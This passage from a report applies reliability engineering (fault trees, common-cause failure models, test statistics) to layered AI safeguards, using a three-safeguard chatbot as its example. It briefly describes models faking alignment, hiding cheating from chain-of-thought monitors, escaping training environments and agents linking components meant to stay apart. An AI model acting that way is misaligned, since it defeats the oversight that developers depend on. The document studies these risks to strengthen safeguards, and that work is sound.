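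Developers accept some dependencies because removing them is impractical. Accepting one properly means recording who decided, on what evidence, and what change would reopen the question. A new version of the base model is an obvious example of such a change, because nobody has yet checked whether each "yes" in the base model's row of the table holds for the new version.

### How aircraft and car makers do it

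Aircraft makers have long used a version of this procedure. Their main guide is ARP4761A, which the engineering society SAE International published in December 2023 to replace the 1996 version. The part on shared failures, called common-cause analysis, consists of three separate searches because engineers have learned that no single method finds every shared cause.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment. They study drawings, and later the aircraft itself, to see how each piece of equipment could affect the equipment around it. A typical finding is a pipe that could leak onto an electrical box. This method would also have been suitable for checking the cables at Browns Ferry.

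Particular risk analysis starts from an outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or fragments from a broken engine, and traces its effects on everything in its path. In July 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems the pilots needed to steer. Each system was a backup for the other two, but all three had lines running through the tail. More than 100 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

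Common mode analysis is the search closest to the chatbot example. Engineers go to each AND gate in the fault trees and check whether the failures beneath it are independent. They look for the same software in two computers, the same batch of parts, the same maintenance crew, or one mistaken requirement that two teams both followed. Airbus addressed some of these dependencies by giving the A320 two types of flight control computer, with different processors and software. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason for caution about how much independence such diversity provides, though the students each worked alone from the same specification, and nobody required them to use different methods.

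All three searches can be adapted to AI. A zone becomes a computing cluster or a network perimeter, and a particular risk might be a stolen password or a poisoned dataset, which an analyst traces through every system it could reach. In aviation, the findings can also block certification, because the rules for large aircraft do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The three-safeguard chatbot would not pass such a rule because its diagram includes b.

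Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its dependent failure analysis covers common-cause failures as well as cascading failures, in which one component's failure makes another fail. For example, the chatbot's input filter could crash, and the backlog of requests could then overwhelm the output filter. The 2018 edition includes a checklist of coupling factors, including shared resources, shared information, identical components, unintended connections, and "systematic" coupling through common tools or development methods. This list is easy to adapt to the chatbot, where "shared information" would cover the contractor's labels and "systematic" coupling would cover the definition of "harmful".

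Carmakers also have a commercial reason to take the analysis seriously. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A carmaker may meet a level D requirement with two components that each satisfy only level B, which is often cheaper, but it must first show that the components are sufficiently independent. An AI developer who advertises three layers of protection has no comparable need to prove that the layers are independent.

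ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which a part breaks or software departs from its specification. A neural network can fail with nothing broken, for example by not recognising a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO 21448 covers hazards from this kind of inadequate performance, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components in vehicles. Its most useful addition for tracing dependencies is probably its treatment of datasets. Engineers write requirements for a dataset, verify it, maintain it and analyse how its defects could lead to harm, much as they would for a physical part. A dataset that two perception systems share then appears on the list of dependencies alongside the power supply. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a standard for machine learning in aircraft. All these documents are written for vehicles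 with a defined job and a bounded environment, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks.

### Versions written for AI

AI researchers have borrowed many of these tools but have made less use of the search for shared causes. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt fault trees and several related techniques to advanced AI. An event tree, for instance, starts from an initiating event and traces its possible outcomes, whereas a fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Failure mode and effects analysis considers what would follow if each component failed, one at a time, so it is thorough about single parts but poor at spotting a cause that affects two. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities they combine. Multiplying the miss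 rates of the chatbot's three safeguards as if they were independent would be an example.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) addresses the step before drawing a fault tree, when assessors must identify the unwanted event at the top. AI developers often test only for commonly cited dangers, so the paper provides a taxonomy of a system's "aspects", including its capabilities, the subjects it knows about and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code). Assessors work through the taxonomy and also consider hazards adjacent to those they have already found. They trace a path from each aspect to harm in society, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

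An assessor might begin with the chatbot's knowledge of chemistry, consider who could misuse it and how, and identify a type of request missing from the test set. That would help close the gap in the test set, but it would not show whether all three safeguards miss the new request. Wisakanto and colleagues list three methodological advances: the hazard search, the tracing of paths and the handling of uncertainty. None of these tests for dependence between safeguards. However, they also insist that assessors write down their assumptions, which could reveal an assumption of independence if the assessor notices making it.

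Dung and Mai do look for dependence between safeguards, by reasoning rather than experiment. Their table of seven techniques and seven failure conditions works rather like the dependency table above, with conditions in place of components. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from ratings by another AI model, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

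- AI capabilities advance to extreme levels or in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares human goals.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- A model behaves well in training and dangerously in situations that training did not cover.

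In fault tree terms, each of these is potentially a cut set with one member. A company that used all three techniques could therefore lose all three layers at once in at least five ways. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap largely to the standard training process that all three techniques depend on, which makes that process the coupling factor.

Dung and Mai are more hopeful about a pair of techniques with different weaknesses. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. According to their table, the only weakness the two techniques share is that both are vulnerable to models that behave well in training and dangerously elsewhere. But each cell in the table is a judgement, and some of these judgements conflict with the text. The closing discussion names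 early pretence as the only weakness of representation engineering, although the table and the detailed analysis also list dangerous behaviour outside training. The table also marks another technique, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, although the text says it may be. These inconsistencies don't affect the finding about the three common techniques, but they make the advice about promising pairs less reliable.

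The table has two other limits for developers. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. They also leave out monitoring and other measures that work after training, so their analysis covers refusal training but not the chatbot's two filters.

### Safety cases

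A developer who has traced the dependencies could record the results in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why their systems are safe enough.

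A safety case for the chatbot might claim that dangerous answers very rarely reach users, argue that three safeguards would all have to fail for one to get through, and offer test results for each safeguard as evidence. A reader could accept every test result and still reject the conclusion, because the argument also assumes that the safeguards do not fail together, and that assumption needs its own evidence. A safety case makes this gap easier to find but does not fill it. Touzet and colleagues say that safety cases do not attempt a comprehensive search for ways a system could cause harm, and they want risk models to inform safety cases, not be replaced by them.

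OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not how staff or customers use a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026).

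The proposed documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring what it does. Parts of it amount to tracing dependencies. For example, OpenAI wants developers to attack every service the model could reach during training, including a cache of web pages, and fix any vulnerabilities they find. The guidelines also keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This rule seems to address a possible common cause of failure. Monitors look for misconduct in that reasoning. If graders also saw it and marked down any admission of cheating, the model could learn to cheat without admitting it, and one flaw in training would weaken both the training and monitoring layers.

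The review process lets staff challenge an assumption of independence. Bu (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case. That makes sense for shared failures because several runs may depend on the same infrastructure.

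None of this tests dependence directly. OpenAI came closer in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it wrote that it uses several layers to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard" and evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. Evaluating the combination is the right approach, but how much it reveals about dependence depends on whether testers attack several layers at once and count the attacks that get past all of them. It also matters who does the testing. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its training environments, and Help Net Security reports that the company expects models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models. If the attacker, the defender and the model in training all come from one base model, they may all overlook the same escape route. This helps if the model in training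 never finds the route, but it is dangerous if further training has taught that model to find it.

### When nobody can list the failures

A fault tree contains only failures that somebody thought of. The list is short for a pump, and engineers have decades of experience with it. A general-purpose AI system accepts any request in any language and may act through tools, so its possible failures have no obvious limit. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that fault trees may be insufficient for such systems, which "can actively generate novel failure paths". Analysts can break down a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet break down a neural network that way. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but said he still worries about "the enumeration pattern", apparently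 meaning the habit of treating a list of risks as complete.

An analyst can list dependencies without being able to list the failures they might cause. Event b in the chatbot's tree stands for any blind spot in the base model, so the analyst could include it without knowing whether it concerned a rare dialect, a disguise or something nobody has invented yet. Likewise, an engineer at Browns Ferry with a map of the cables could have seen that one room held the controls for several cooling systems, without guessing what would start a fire there. A developer can also check records to find out which base model a filter came from, who labelled the data and which cloud account pays for the servers.

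Tracing dependencies works well for components that the developer chose and documented, but less well for those inside a supplier's product. A buyer could follow the procedure correctly and still list Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 as two separate base models, even though their errors are almost identical. A contract that requires suppliers to disclose where their models and data came from would help, as long as the suppliers have that information.

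Some correlated failures, like those in Eckhardt and Lee's model, have no shared component behind them. An analyst could list every dependency, find none in common and still be wrong to multiply the safeguards' miss rates. A list of dependencies can therefore rule out independence but not establish it. The developer needs joint test results for that, though these also have limits when failures are rare.

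Analysts still need some idea of the possible failures. Nearly every AI safeguard depends on electricity, the internet and people who read English, so an analyst who marked every shared dependency would mark almost everything. To decide which dependencies to spend money on, the analyst has to imagine what could go wrong with each. Broad descriptions such as "this part gives wrong answers", "this part stops" and "an attacker controls this part" cover many of the possibilities. They are enough to distinguish an outage that only stops the chatbot from responding from one that removes its filters.

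Shared dependencies are hardest to trace in systems that create new ones after the analyst has finished. A model that can run code may find a password that opens both the filter and the log of what the filter missed, giving two safeguards that were designed to be separate a common weakness. Agents that a developer meant to keep apart may also find a way to communicate. OpenAI's testers now have models try to do this and to reach the live internet. An analyst can prepare for such links by adding the event "the model connects these two" for each pair of supposedly separate parts, then asking the security team what would prevent it. Ten parts make 45 pairs, which is tedious but feasible. The thousands of services in a large company's research cluster make millions of pairs, so the analyst has to isolate whole groups of services instead and try to break through the boundaries between them.

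## Estimating the likelihood of a shared failure

The redrawn fault tree for the three-safeguard chatbot shows that one blind spot in the base model could let a dangerous answer through. The developer also needs to know how often that is likely to happen. Suppose each safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests. If they miss independently, all three miss the same request with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Reliability engineers have several models for correcting that figure to account for shared failures, each needing only one or a few extra numbers. The arithmetic is simple, but defensible values for those numbers are much harder to find, especially for AI.

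### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that come from a cause it shares with its duplicates. Let Q be the probability that one safeguard misses a harmful request, and β the share of those misses that come from a shared cause. A fraction βQ of requests then gets past every safeguard at once, and each safeguard separately misses another (1 − β)Q. For m safeguards,

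$$P(\text{all } m \text{ miss}) \approx \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^m + \beta Q$$

With Q = 0.01, β = 0.1 and three safeguards, the probability that all three fail is (0.009)³ + 0.001, or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

| Chatbot design | Requests that get past every safeguard, per million harmful ones |
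|---|---|
| Three safeguards, independent | 1 |
| Three safeguards, β = 0.1 | 1,001 |
| Four safeguards, β = 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Three safeguards, β = 0.05 | 501 |
| Three safeguards, β = 0.01 | 101 |

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness stops less than one extra request per million, whereas it would cut the joint miss rate by a factor of 100 if the safeguards failed independently. Halving β roughly halves the joint miss rate until β falls to about 1 in 10,000, where independent misses contribute about as much to that rate as shared ones.

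Improving the individual safeguards does little for users unless it also reduces shared misses. If each miss rate falls to 0.5% and shared misses fall in proportion, the joint miss rate halves. But if the developer fixes only the faults unique to each safeguard, β rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and 1 request in 1,000 still gets past all three, even though each safeguard's test score has improved greatly.

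*Common-Cause Failures* notes that the model also behaves oddly when β changes. Because the model holds Q fixed, repairing half of the shared blind spots raises its estimate of each safeguard's individual misses from 0.9% to 0.95% of requests, although nothing has made them more common. Measuring Q again after the repair corrects this, but analysts often forget to do it.

### Failures that affect only some safeguards

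A more serious limitation is that a shared cause in this model always defeats every component. In practice, bad labels from the chatbot's contractor could weaken both filters and leave the refusal training intact. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, two program versions each failed on 5% of inputs and failed together on 1.69%. The model reproduces that result with a β of about 0.31, but with the same β it predicts that three versions all fail on 1.58% of inputs, more than twice the true figure of 0.69%.

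*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear risk assessments mainly use two models that allow for partial failures. To illustrate how they work, suppose a log records 100 failure events in groups of three similar safeguards. One safeguard failed in 94 events, two failed together in 4, and all three failed together in 2, for a total of 94 + 8 + 6 = 108 individual safeguard failures.

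The multiple Greek letter model adds one letter for each further component that can fail. β is now the probability that, when a particular safeguard has failed, at least one other failed from the same cause. In the log, this was true of 14 of the 108 individual failures, or 0.13. The next letter, γ, is the probability that a failure shared by at least two safeguards extends to a third, which is 6 of those 14, or 0.43. The probability that one shared cause defeats all three is then βγQ, or about 0.00056 (1 in 1,800) if Q is still 0.01.

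The alpha-factor model works with events, not individual failures. For a group of m components, α_k is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of them fail. If n_k is the number of such events in the log, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j}, \qquad Q_k = \frac{k}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}} \cdot \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_t} \cdot Q, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{k=1}^{m} k\,\alpha_k$$

Here Q_k is the probability that one cause disables a particular set of k components and no others, and α_t is the average number of components that fail per event. The term with m − 1 above k − 1 is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components from the remaining m − 1. This version of the formula assumes that operators test all the components at the same time.

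In the log, α₁ = 0.94, α₂ = 0.04 and α₃ = 0.02, so α_t = 0.94 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.02 = 1.08. The probability that one cause defeats all three safeguards is

$$Q_3 = \frac{3}{1} \times \frac{0.02}{1.08} \times 0.01 \approx 0.00056$$

This matches the Greek letter result. For each pair, Q₂ is (2/2) × (0.04/1.08) × 0.01, or about 0.00037. All three safeguards can also miss a request if a shared cause defeats two and the third fails separately, but this adds only about 2% to the total.

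An analyst can estimate the alpha factors without knowing how often the components worked. This is useful in practice because maintenance logs record failures far more reliably than successes. The analyst takes the proportions from the log and gets Q from another source, such as a test of one component.

The beta-factor model, fitted to the same log with β = 0.13, gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 770, more than double the alpha-factor figure. It can also give too low a rate. If the chatbot blocks a request only when at least two of the three safeguards flag it, two misses are enough for harm to occur. The beta-factor model then gives 1 in 660, compared with 1 in 530 from the alpha factors, because it leaves out shared causes that affect exactly two safeguards.

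Neither of the richer models fits the chatbot perfectly, because both usually assume that any two components are equally likely to fail together, and the two filters have more in common with each other than with the refusal training. The estimates also depend on rare events, so one more triple failure in the log would raise Q₃ by almost half.

### Where industrial values come from

Engineers estimate the likelihood of a shared failure from recorded failures, checklists or expert judgement. Nuclear operators and regulators in several countries pool their records through the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange, because a single plant has too few shared failures to base an estimate on.

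A new design has no failure record, so an analyst may score its features. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on, for example, whether duplicate channels are physically separate, whether they use different technology, whether different people maintain them, and how well the staff are trained. Each "yes" adds points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor. According to *Common-Cause Failures*, the result is always between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that trigger a safety action, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry it out.

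The British nuclear industry's standard approach, the unified partial method, scores eight factors, including separation, safety culture and how well engineers understand the design. Its basic form adds up weighted scores, but shared failures are so rare that it is difficult to check the weights against data, or even to show that the scores should be added. A checklist like this helps analysts compare their assumptions, but its output still depends on someone's judgement of how much each factor matters.

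### Shared failures in nuclear control software

The closest precedent for AI safeguards is probably the digital control software in nuclear plants. A plant may have four redundant divisions that can each help shut down the reactor, all running copies of the same program. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has spent several years developing ways to estimate how often such copies fail together.

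Idaho National Laboratory treats software failures differently from pump failures because software doesn't wear out. Its *Consideration for CCF Modeling* gives two conditions for a shared failure: copies of a program contain the same defect, and the same situation activates it. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that all the copies then fail, because software does exactly what its code specifies. As an example of different programs failing alike, it cites four mathematics packages from different companies, written in different programming languages, that produced the same incorrect results in 1990.

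The laboratory's hybrid model resembles the beta-factor model but allows one component to belong to several groups, each with its own coupling factor. For group n, the shared failure probability is

$$Q_{CCF,n} = \phi_n\, Q_{CC,n}$$

Q_CC,n is the total probability of failure from what the group has in common, and φ_n is the fraction of that probability that comes from failures of the whole group. Adding the results for all of a component's groups gives its total probability of a shared failure. The chatbot's output filter would belong to one group with the input filter and the refusal training, because all three share a base model, and to another with only the input filter, because the two share a contractor.

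Analysts set φ by grading seven kinds of defence from A (weak) to E (strong). The seven include testing, safety culture, and how similar the components' inputs are. Adding up the published scores gives a φ of 0.76 if every grade is A, 0.024 if every grade is C, and 0.0008 if every grade is E. Input similarity counts for almost a third of the total. If that grade drops from C to A while the other six stay at C, φ rises from 0.024 to 0.26. This would be serious for a chatbot whose refusal training and input filter both depend on the same request.

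The model still needs the software's failure probability. For tested software, the laboratory's method classifies the defects found and estimates what kinds of failure they would cause. Researchers had to read about 1,000 defect reports by hand to link the defect classes to kinds of failure, and some of the resulting figures were uncertain by more than 100%.

BAHAMAS uses development records to estimate the failure probability of software with little or no test data. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method estimates the chance of human error in each development task and the chance that reviewers miss the resulting defect. It then calculates the failure probability from these estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability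 attached to each link. When several components run the same software, the result serves as an estimate of their shared defects.

Some of the inputs require a generous analogy. The error rates come from a method for people who operate power plants, so in one case study the researchers treated defining a software project's purpose as equivalent to a team diagnosing an abnormal event. The formula for reviews is also largely an assumption. If G is the expected probability of a type of defect given a review, the probability that it remains is

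$$G\,e^{-TR}$$

where T grades how much the reviewers covered, up to 4, and R is the average number of reviews per task, up to 3. Full marks on both divide the probability by about 160,000. Bao and colleagues chose an exponential curve because early reviews usually help most, and it gave results similar to the older human-error method. But that method was not designed for software either. They also assume that errors in different stages of development are independent, so a misunderstanding that affects both the design and the tests could escape the estimate.

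Analysts often use a figure of one software failure in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), which Shorthill and colleagues say can be considered conservative. The laboratory's estimates for one plant's system were close to that figure. A later version of BAHAMAS dropped the assumption that developers were certain to introduce a defect. This change and adjusted parameters significantly lowered the estimated probability of a shared failure. Shorthill and colleagues recommend supplementing such results with further analysis as data arrive, because the method involves no real-world testing. How to quantify Q_CC for each group is still a topic for future research.

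Shorthill, Ban and colleagues describe a lack of consensus on how to assess the reliability of digital control systems in *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*. In a 2026 report for the US nuclear regulator, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, Liu and Ma still list shared failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges.

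### Why AI developers cannot borrow these values

Evidence on language models suggests that a β of 0.1, the top of the IEC 61508 range, may not be a cautious choice for the chatbot. For two components that fail rarely and equally often, β is close to the correlation between their errors. Among the RewardBench judges, that correlation was 0.42 for some pairings of models and 0.07 for another. Judging answers is a different task from filtering requests, so neither number can be used as the chatbot's β. But they differ by a factor of six, so there is little reason to trust a default value.

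There is no failure history to settle the matter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports concerns that developers may highlight successes and leave out failures, and that records of AI incidents often lack detail about which tools or capabilities were involved. A log like the one in the alpha-factor example would need to show which safeguards failed in each event. It would be misleading if it left out events in which one filter failed and another caught the request.

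AI systems also change too quickly for anyone to build up such a record. Two valves of the same model stay similar for decades, but a developer may replace the chatbot's base model within months, after which the old β no longer applies.

An even more basic problem is that someone may be choosing the inputs, whereas a pump doesn't fail more often because an opponent has studied it. The chatbot's figure of 1 in 1,000 holds only for a particular mix of harmful requests. An attacker can send only the hard ones, as in the Eckhardt-Lee example, and the chance of getting past all three safeguards may then be close to 1. An estimate of β is therefore of little use without a description of the requests it was based on.

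The Idaho methods have further problems with AI systems because of how developers build them. BAHAMAS traces defects to tasks in which somebody made a mistake, but a gap in the training data can leave a neural network with a blind spot even if nobody made an identifiable mistake. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so a safeguard that misses a request today may catch it tomorrow. The argument that a shared defect always defeats the whole group is therefore weaker for such systems.

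### Estimating without a failure record

The safest substitute is to use the miss rate of the best safeguard as an upper limit, which requires no estimate of dependence. Three safeguards cannot all miss a request more often than the best of them does, so if one of them misses 1%, the joint miss rate is at most 1%. Using this limit as the estimate is the same as setting β to 1. The limit holds however much the safeguards have in common, provided that the 1% is right for the requests they will face. A developer who wants to claim a lower figure has to supply evidence of independence.

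Bounds like this can be too cautious to guide spending. Nuclear operators who worked with Shorthill and colleagues worried that conservative assumptions can make software failures dominate a plant's risk estimate. An operator who believed such an estimate might neglect a worse problem elsewhere.

Banded estimates, such as those in Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook, let assessors place β between 0.01 and 0.1 or between 0.1 and 1 without settling on an exact value. The lower band gives the chatbot a joint miss rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the upper band gives a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the developer can tolerate only 1 in 100,000, the design fails in both bands, so a more exact estimate is unnecessary.

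To choose a band, a developer can use structured expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting and combining people's judgements. Typically, a facilitator gives every expert the same evidence and asks for separate estimates with ranges, so that the most confident person doesn't set the answer. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates. A good question about the chatbot would be concrete, such as "Of 100 harmful requests that the output filter misses, how many will the input filter and the refusal training also miss?"

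Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that fits a probability distribution to the experts' answers for each step of a scenario. A computer then draws random values from these distributions and combines them, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range of outcomes. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty but doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

Suitable experts are scarce because few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is changing it. Some workshop participants suggested that skilled general forecasters could partly fill the gap. Others wanted to test whether language models could stand in for experts, and some recent studies have found that the models' estimates correlate highly with people's. Jackson and colleagues warn that this would be circular, since the estimator would be built in the same way as the system it assesses.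 A language model that estimates how often models share a blind spot may have that blind spot itself.

Bayesian networks make the dependence explicit. Suppose the chatbot's base model has a blind spot that covers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. Each safeguard misses 90% of the requests in the blind spot and 0.9% of all others, and there is no other link between the safeguards. The joint miss rate is then

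$$0.001 \times 0.9^3 + 0.999 \times 0.009^3 \approx 0.00073$$

or about 1 in 1,400. The beta-factor model is essentially the special case in which every safeguard misses everything in the blind spot.

The network can also update probabilities when given evidence. If both filters have missed a request, the probability that it falls in the blind spot rises from 0.1% to 91%, and the probability that the refusal training will miss it too rises from about 1% to 82%. In the same way, incident records can correct an estimate made before release.

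As a network grows, it soon requires more probabilities than anyone has. An event with ten possible yes-or-no causes requires a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations, unless the analyst makes simplifying assumptions. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modeling an attacker who changes tactics when the developer improves a filter.

### What the 2026 workshop left unresolved

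Jackson and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. One open problem they identify is dependence between the parameters of a risk model. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Describing these relationships may require new parameters that are too uncertain to be worth adding.

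Nobody can yet check a whole risk model against outcomes, because the catastrophes it describes have not happened and records of near misses are poor. Experiments can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters less, though the result can still be wrong.

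A risk model includes only some of the ways harm could occur, so its total may be a lower bound even if every number in it is right. A lower bound can help a developer compare two fixes, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

Jackson and colleagues favour using several risk models with different assumptions, and would have more confidence in an estimate if the models agreed. That is reasonable if the models really are different. If they all rely on the same few experts, or all assume the chatbot's safeguards are independent, their agreement results from that shared source or assumption.

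### Whether a rough number helps

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that making one is useful even if the result is poor. Jackson and colleagues say that building a risk model clarifies assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence before anyone enters final numbers. In the chatbot example, a developer who writes "one in a million" has assumed that β is almost zero, and a colleague can ask why. A developer who writes "three layers of protection" has made the same assumption, but it is harder to challenge.

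Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models are worth building with such weak data, since extra detail can make results seem more accurate than they are when they depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A chatbot's developer could also publish an estimate of "1 in 1,000" without saying that β was a guess.

How precisely a developer needs to estimate β depends on the decision. Halving β lowers the three-safeguard chatbot's joint miss rate more than adding a fourth similar safeguard does, as long as β is above about 0.0002 (1 miss in 5,000 is shared). An analyst who guessed 0.1 when the true value was 0.001 would therefore still give the right advice. But the same mistake would put the joint miss rate at about 1 in 1,000 instead of about 1 in 90,000, so a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly reject the chatbot.

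## What testing before release can show about rare failures

A developer who doesn't want to guess β can send harmful requests through all three of the chatbot's safeguards together and count how many get past. If the safeguards fail independently, the expected rate is one in a million, so the count will almost always be zero. But the count would often be zero even if the true rate were much higher. How much higher depends on the number of tests and how much they differ from each other.

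### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. For a system that people use 10 million times a day, that allows 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

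Even so, the chatbot's developer can learn something useful about β from 10,000 tests. If none of 10,000 harmful requests gets past all three safeguards, the joint miss rate is below 0.03%. Since each safeguard misses 1% of requests, β is below about 0.03. This rules out a β of 0.1, because about ten requests would then have got through. To support the figure of one in a million, the developer would need to test 3 million harmful requests without any getting through.

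### Many tests that count as few

Test writers can produce 10,000 prompts quickly by writing 100 templates and filling in each one 100 ways, for example with the names of different poisons. A filter that recognises a template will probably catch most of its variants, and a filter that doesn't may miss most of them. The template is then a coupling factor between tests. To correct for it, statisticians divide the number of tests by the design effect:

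$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 prompts count as about 198 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%, which at 10 million uses a day would allow up to about 150,000 failures a day. The same correction reduced three forecasting models to the equivalent of about 1.2 independent ones.

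| 10,000 clean tests | Equivalent independent tests | Limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 templates, ρ = 0.5 | 1,818 | 0.17% |
| 100 templates, ρ = 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 100 templates, ρ = 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 templates, ρ = 1 | 100 | 3% |

An upper limit of 1.5% would be useless to the chatbot's developer, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed 1% anyway. The developer needs more templates, because generating more prompts from the same ones hardly helps. With 100 templates and ρ = 0.5, even a million prompts count as only about 200 independent tests.

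When every test passes, the results also give no information about ρ, because they don't vary. The developer has to estimate ρ from other data, such as an earlier model's failures. The correction is approximate for rare failures, because the exact limit depends on how those failures cluster.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers met this problem in aviation long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this is not an unreasonable demand, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They then asked what anyone could conclude from software that had run for a time t₀ without failing. For an assessor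 who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and assumes that it is constant, the answer is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is therefore only one half. For the same chance of a billion hours without a failure, the system would first have to run for a billion hours of testing without one, which is about 114,000 years. The same calculation works for uses instead of hours. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 10 million uses will all be free of failures is about 1 in 1,000.

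To claim more, an assessor must start with a strong belief that the software is reliable, and needs evidence for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual sources, such as the developer's track record, could supply enough. If a method has worked on all n earlier products, and the assessor again starts with no opinion, the chance that it works on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, even assuming the new product resembles the old ones. Redundancy is another source, but an assessor who can't assume that failures are independent has to measure how dependent they are, which requires the same impractical amount of testing. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

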